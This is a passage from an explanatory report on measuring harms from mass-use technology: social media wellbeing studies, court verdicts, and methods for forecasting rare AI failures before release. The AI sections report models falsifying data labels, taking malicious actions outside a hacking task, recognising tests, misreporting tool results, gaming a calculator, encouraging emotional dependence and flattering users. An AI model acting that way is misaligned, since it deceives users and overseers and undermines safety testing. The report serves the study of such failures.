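They also think the largest effects may be on whole groups. If most teenagers move their social lives online, those without accounts have fewer people to meet in person. In one study they cite, college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students would quit too, the average price fell below zero, meaning students would pay to make it happen. An experiment that removes one person from social media, or changes one person's feed, can't measure the effect of making the same change for everyone.

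Part of Haidt and Rausch's case doesn't depend on averages. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million victims a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the calculation assumes that everyone aged 10 to 19 on any platform faces the same risk as 13-to-15-year-olds on Instagram. Even a total several times smaller would be a serious harm, and detecting it would not require a sensitive wellbeing scale.

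### Paying people to leave

Experiments can separate the effect of social media on mood from the effect of mood on social media use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly chose some of about 1,700 American Facebook users and paid them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed up about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD relative to the control group. The researchers note that the correlational methods in much earlier work would have given a far larger effect.

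*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports a much larger version, run in 2020 with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving the platform.

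Leaving Facebook for the extra five weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, though this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider project. These effects would move a typical Facebook user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th, and a typical Instagram user to the 51.6th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

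After a post on X presented these results as shocking, Reason (2025) replied that the study had found little evidence of harm. The study's comparisons could support either reading. The Facebook effect is 22% as large as that of the average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials, which is a lot for something that costs nothing. But it is only an eighth of the gap in emotional state between Republicans and Democrats in the sample.

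The results also depend on what people did instead. Phone tracking showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. So the Instagram experiment mostly compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with time away from screens. If all these apps are equally bad for people, the comparison would show no effect.

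The experiment gives some support to the concern about young women. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were only borderline significant. The benefits of leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35.

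Heavier users didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones. But this doesn't really test the claim about heavy users, because every participant was an adult, and the people in the control groups whose phones the researchers tracked averaged only about two hours a day across all social media apps. The American teenagers Haidt and Rausch worry about average nearly five hours.

Haidt and Rausch prefer a review of 32 smaller trials with 5,544 participants. On average, cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD, and raised wellbeing by 0.22 SD. These effects are several times those in the 2020 experiment, which may be because reducing all social media does more good than quitting one platform. But the trials averaged fewer than 200 people each, which makes their estimates noisy, and small trials are more likely to be published if their results are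 striking.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics, found an average effect of 0.088 SD across 27 studies and concluded that the effect could be zero. His estimate is almost the same as the result of the 2018 experiment, which many people cite as evidence that Facebook does harm. Researchers who reanalysed his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while breaks of more than a week made them feel better by 0.156 SD.

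Wellbeing isn't the only thing people care about. In the 2018 experiment, the typical user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180. Multiplying that average by 172 million American users gives an apparent benefit of $31 billion every four weeks. Yet 80% of those who left said it had been good for them. If people demand money partly because they would be the only one of their friends to leave, as the survey of students suggests, the $31 billion overstates what Facebook is worth to its users as a group.

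### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other colleges in stages, which allows a test that includes effects on whole groups. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived at their college, using colleges that didn't yet have it as a control group.

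Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival would explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

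The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at the highest risk of mental illness. It also grew over the two and a half years that the data cover.

The method assumes that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at all the colleges. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts this, because Facebook went to elite universities first and to many community colleges last. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the supposed effect of Facebook. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant.

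Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out those colleges could make the effect look too small, because their students were at higher risk and had used Facebook the longest. Eckles answered that, because of their higher starting risk, these students' mental health might have changed differently even without Facebook. He still considers the study one of the better ones in the field.

If group effects are much larger than individual ones, Facebook's arrival at a whole college should have had a much larger effect than one person's departure. But the two estimates are nearly the same, at 0.085 and 0.09 SD. This counts somewhat against Haidt and Rausch, though perhaps not by much, since Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and students didn't carry it around on smartphones. For the same reason, the college study is no evidence about harm from recommendation systems.

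### From an average to a number of cases

Suppose that distress follows a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, and that 10% of people score above the cutoff for a clinical condition. The cutoff is then 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone's distress rises by d, the share above the cutoff becomes

1 − Φ(1.28 − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. For d = 0.09, the share is about 11.7%. The extra 1.7% is 17 million people in every billion. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates.

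| Estimate | Shift | Share above the cutoff | Extra people per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 SD | 10.7% | 7 million |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 SD | 11.1% | 11 million |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | 0.085 SD | 11.6% | 16 million |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 SD | 11.7% | 17 million |
| Wellbeing in the 32 smaller trials | 0.22 SD | 14.4% | 44 million |

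According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, accepts that many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 standard deviations fairly trivial. But it argues that such an effect could still mean substantial harm across millions or billions of young people.

Haidt and Rausch do a similar calculation with the 0.22 SD figure. They use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. On a normal curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD reduces this to 5.0%, so they say that cutting down on social media could reduce depression by about a third. With the 0.060 SD effect from the 2020 Facebook experiment, the share falls only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a tenth.

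If the shift is uniform, the people counted in a figure like 17 million were already just below the cutoff and are now just above it. Their distress rose by exactly as much as everyone else's, and a doctor would hardly notice the change in any of them. Readers could therefore wrongly take the figure to mean that 17 million healthy people became ill. The count also excludes the 100 million people per billion who were already above the cutoff and got slightly worse.

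The shift probably isn't uniform. The same average of 0.09 SD could come from a random 5% of users who each get worse by 1.8 SD, while the other 95% are unaffected. The share of that 5% above the cutoff would then rise from 10% to 70%, which is 30 million new cases per billion instead of 17 million, and most of those people would be much worse off than before. If the affected 5% were all above the cutoff already, the average would still be the same and there would be no new cases, but many ill people would become far more ill. The college study found larger effects on vulnerable students, which suggests at least some concentration, although the 2020 experiment found no significant difference between people who started out happy and those who started out unhappy.

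The effect also has to be real. A sample of 20,000 people reduces random error but not bias. People who know they have been paid to leave Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. If this raised their scores by 0.03 SD, it would account for half of the Facebook effect in 2020 and, across a billion people, add about 5 million cases that don't exist. Paying the control group to leave for a week made this bias less likely, but the researchers say they can't rule it out. The estimate could also be too low, because leaving for five weeks may not undo all the harm of having used a platform for ten years.

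The cutoff is another problem, because the 2020 experiment asked three questions about people's feelings over the past four weeks, which aren't enough to diagnose depression. Braghieri and colleagues did link their index to a standard depression questionnaire. From their baseline of 25%, a shift of 0.085 SD on a normal curve would raise the share with depression by 2.8 points, but they estimated 2 points. The simple calculation is therefore about 40% too high in the one case where it can be checked, perhaps because a shift on one scale doesn't carry over fully to another.

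None of these corrections makes the number small. Even a tenth of 17 million is 1.7 million people per billion. But the result depends on an estimated effect of a few hundredths of an SD, and researchers can't easily tell a real effect that small from a flaw in the experiment.

### Whether small effects add up over time

Adding an effect over many people is only arithmetic. Psychologists also disagree about whether small effects build up within one person.

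David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that researchers dismiss small effects too quickly. In an old example they discuss, a baseball player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat, less than the 0.4% for technology and wellbeing. But a player bats hundreds of times a season, and over that many turns skill matters a great deal. They suggest that a correlation of 0.05, though very small for a single event, can have real consequences before long.

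Farid Anvari and colleagues, including Orben and Przybylski, replied to this line of argument in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* (2023). They worry that psychologists who used to dismiss all small effects will now accept all of them as important. Some processes amplify an effect over time, but others counteract it, such as when people get used to something or change their behaviour. They therefore argue that anyone who claims a small effect matters should explain how it builds up, in a way that others can check.

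Effects on mood don't add up like hits in baseball, which stay on the scoreboard. If Facebook lowered wellbeing by a further 0.09 SD every four weeks, the average user would lose more than 1 SD in a year. The actual decline among Americans aged 18 to 24, measured on a different scale, was 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, from all causes together. The growing effect in the college study suggests that some accumulation is possible, but it must be far slower than simple addition.

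In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly tested whether chatbots' effects on political opinions accumulate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

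| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

If small nudges simply added up, two months of them should have had a larger effect. But the nudges may have been rare, because most people don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy. A biased chatbot has many more chances to nudge someone who asks it for relationship advice every night.

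Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But among a billion users, a covert shift of 1 percentage point would change about 10 million answers, and open persuasion would change as many if only about 5% of users had such a conversation.

But 10 million changed answers would not necessarily change the outcome of a vote. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of a policy would partly cancel out. A company that wanted to swing an election would push everyone the same way, but it would gain no votes from people who already agreed with it. Some elections, though, are close enough for half a percentage point to decide them.

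### What the courts decided about cause

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

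The jurors did decide a question of cause. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether YouTube's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", and they answered yes. They reached the same conclusion about Meta. In California law, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but needn't be the only or main cause. As in most civil cases, the jurors only had to find it more likely than not that the negligence was such a factor.

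The verdict supports the claim that these products harmed KGM, but it can't show how many others they harmed. It is compatible with an average effect of 0.04 SD, or even of zero if the products help as much as they hurt. A small average is also no reason to reject the verdict, since KGM might be one of the few people for whom the effect is large.

The verdict isn't final. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

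The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection laws, according to The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026). The sum is much larger, but the verdict is weaker evidence about mental health, because a consumer protection claim, like those the states have brought against OpenAI, can succeed without proof that the product harmed a particular person.

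The August 2026 settlement involved the most money but decided the least about cause, because it ended the Oakland trial eight days after it began, before the jury could reach a verdict. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently because it included a large award for Texas.

Whether or not its products cause depression, Meta had good reasons to settle. It had said in a court filing that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, about 80 times the $17 billion it agreed to pay, although legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible. The settlement is also less than a tenth of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the company can pay it over ten years. The states got changes to the product without having to prove how much harm it does.

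Those changes could eventually provide better evidence than the trial would have. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the proposed terms, which needed a court's approval, limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block the apps from midnight to 6 am unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Meta would also have to hide like counts from these users. If the terms take effect, researchers could compare teenagers just under 18 with those who have just turned 18, and see what happens when nearly all of a teenager's friends have the same limits. Teenagers could spoil the comparison by moving to TikTok, as many adults in the 2020 experiment moved to other apps. But Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount, so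 the states have a strong reason to press both companies to agree.

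## Whether rare failures can be predicted before release

A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million may not appear before release, because developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while its users send billions. This makes rare failures different from a slight harm that affects everyone, which a large enough study will detect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each conversation. The chance that n independent test conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

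(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very nearly e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

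| Test conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate per conversation | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, not estimates. A model that passes 10,000 test conversations might never fail, but the developer can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion conversations from that test alone. To lower the limit to one failure, the developer would need to test three times as many conversations as the billion it wanted to predict.

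OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels. Apollo then did 20,000 runs with a prompt that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. By the rule of three, the true rate with this prompt is probably below 0.015% of runs. The explanation clearly helped, but a billion such runs could still include 150,000 with false labels.

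The rule also applies only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems with an easier, off-limits target nearby, and Astra never attacked that target. But the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations of hard hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it's unclear whether it would do the same in a real one.

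### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that only counts failures ignores how close a query that got a safe answer came to getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use this information to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". If a query has a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, a developer who tries it once will almost certainly see a safe answer, but the developer can still measure that probability.

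The queries most likely to elicit a harmful answer usually account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and another has a 10% chance. That one query accounts for 99% of the expected failures. A mass audience will also send stranger queries than any small test contains. A kind of query that makes up one in 100,000 queries has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but will appear about 10,000 times in a billion.

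Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is a one-in-1,000 event.
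4. They fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It shows that the extremes of many different distributions follow one of three patterns. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, called Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

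ln S = aψ + b

when ψ is high enough, where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

With invented numbers, a forecast might look like this.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
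| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The chances are 10^−6, 10^−4, 10^−2.7 and 10^−1.8, so each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to get instructions for making that substance. They measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

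The forecasts for the single riskiest query, across all the sizes tested, were less accurate. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The average error was still less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small, but over a billion uses, a one-in-a-million failure would be expected about 1,000 times and a one-in-a-billion failure about once.

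Jones and colleagues also looked at ordinary use, where nobody is trying to get a harmful answer. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test instructions had yet made the model favour the bad option.

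The largest jump tested was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold jump, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. In the invented example, if the riskiest test query had a chance of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in 60 to one in 160.

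### Making rare failures common enough to count

The forecasting method needs elicitation probabilities, and small ones take many samples to measure. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a developer who collects 500 answers has a 5% chance of seeing one. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the chance that a model produces one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words.

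Angell and colleagues use a standard technique called importance sampling to count all harmful answers with less compute. They take answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would have produced them.

To make the less safe version, they add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. Suppose that half of this version's answers to some query are harmful, and that each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each one then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is

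(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

If the original model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the less safe version gives it with probability Q(x), each harmful answer sampled from the less safe version gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). Each harmful answer x then adds an average of Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) per sample, so the weighted count divided by the number of samples equals, on average, the original model's true rate of harmful answers.

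The estimate is correct on average only if the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. It can also be very noisy if the two models are too different, because most of the less safe version's harmful answers will then be ones the original would almost never write. Angell and colleagues therefore tried different strengths of the added pattern, and also tried letting the less safe version write only the beginning of an answer before the original took over.

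The method's estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts. It saved more effort on sycophancy, which was rarer in the tests.

Their work also shows that testing only one answer per request can hide differences in safety between models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked equally safe when each answered every harmful request once. After 10,000 answers per request, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests, and Llama to 74%.

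Small changes in wording can also change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Users will phrase a question in far more than 25 ways, so a test that uses one wording can miss a failure that many of them will see.

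The researchers then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This was much easier than predicting what happens after a release, because they split the rewordings at random and versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. The larger group was also only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude, though the developers could. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models that answer without reasoning first, and only on single exchanges. The method uses an AI judge to label harmful answers, so false alarms can outnumber real failures when those are very rare, as they can in counts of users in distress.

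### When real queries differ from test queries

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their approach once they see how a model responds, and that people will find new uses for a more capable model.

Even a small gap in test coverage can matter. Suppose a test leaves out a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of real conversations, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those. That adds 10,000 failures in a billion conversations, and no amount of testing on the other 99% would reveal them.

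### Replaying old conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can base its tests on real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks a random point in a past ChatGPT conversation, deletes everything after the user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looks for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model to see whether the tests predicted its behaviour correctly.

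Replays predicted the direction of large changes much better than hard test prompts did. The replays were right in 12 of 13 cases, while the hard prompts did about as well as a coin toss in those same cases. OpenAI reports that the typical error across all forecasts for three releases was a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for eight. The table shows five of the 20 kinds that Williams and colleagues tracked, including those most relevant to users in distress.

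| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

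The forecast correctly predicted that false claims about tools would become about three times as common. But it was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, and three times too low for emotional dependence. If OpenAI had relied on the forecast alone, the company would have expected both problems to become rarer, but both became much more common.

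Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools worked. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic. The researchers had already improved theirs and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the real rates. So the forecasts in the table weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

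Replays also generate only one new reply at a time. The earlier messages in each conversation come from the old model, so a replay can't fully show what happens when the new model agrees with someone's delusion for three weeks. Simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were about how often single replies break the rules.

Another advantage of the method is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it picked out about 99% or more of the conventional ones. It labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so even a very large test that finds no failures could be misleading.

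This advantage may be shrinking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of other models. In Apollo's tests the figure was between 41% and 51%, depending on how much reasoning Astra did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are weak evidence of how well Astra will behave, both because Astra mentioned the possibility of a test so often and because Apollo had little time.

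In the same replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, while the previous model received 73. Neither received a flag at the highest severity, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, such behaviour could still occur in up to one task in 18,000. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers', so the results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to the effects of a public release.

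Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. WildChat may therefore be least useful for predicting failures in conversations with people in crisis.

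### Failures nobody thought to test for

Jones and colleagues have to choose a behaviour before they can forecast it, and Angell and colleagues need a judge set up to detect a specified behaviour. Neither method helps with a failure that nobody has chosen to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

Replays can help somewhat, because an AI can read all the new replies and look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that this would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But this is a single example, tested only in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

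They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations might miss it. They assumed that the AI would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With these assumptions, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of twenty, and the limit is 20/700,000, or about one reply in 35,000. In a billion replies, a new kind of misbehaviour could therefore occur more than 28,000 times without the search finding it.

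OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure known kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in June 2025, so a failure at that rate would occur about 90,000 times a week. A failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the biased selection, much as importance sampling does. This should work well for failures in recognisably risky conversations, such as those about suicide. It would do little for failures that occur in ordinary conversations, or that arise only when people use a new model in ways they never used the old one.

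## How fast a fault shared by every user was found and reversed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people so readily that some of the company's testers were uneasy about it before the release. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, so anyone who opened ChatGPT the weekend of the release was likely to get the faulty version.

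OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on May 2 and gives much more detail about the cause. A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It adds several facts that the company left out, including the internal names of the two versions involved, GG and HH.

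### Four days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts replacing GG with HH |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout of HH is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes ChatGPT's standing instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring GG |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have GG back, and paying users are due to follow later that day |

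Users complained almost at once. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes a reply that called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". According to the title of the Reddit post containing the reply, ChatGPT also advised putting $30,000 into the plan. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

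Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality. By April 26 he had also admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for "flatters too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored the feedback over the weekend and had reached a decision by Sunday.

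OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A system prompt can be rewritten quickly, but rewriting it can't undo what a model has learned in training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point at the time, and OpenAI later said much the same. Restoring GG, the earlier version, took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Even so, most users had HH, the faulty version, for only about four days. By comparison, Facebook took more than three years to start reducing the weight of comments and shares on political posts.

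### How changes that each looked good combined badly

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, it trains a model on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

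The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 in user ratings.

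| Weight on user ratings | Score of the candid reply | Score of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20%, one change that adds ten points leaves the candid reply ahead, but two such changes put the flattering reply ahead. The real training was far more complicated, but a company that tests changes one at a time can miss this kind of interaction.

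OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly about the ratings. In April, the company said it generally uses thumbs-up data to shape its models, but in May it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on that data. In his post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for years. OpenAI had also seen memory, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

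Much as Facebook did in 2018, the company gave more weight to a measure of what people respond to, and got more of whatever raises that measure.

### Why the review let it through

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked for harm by malicious users and bad answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

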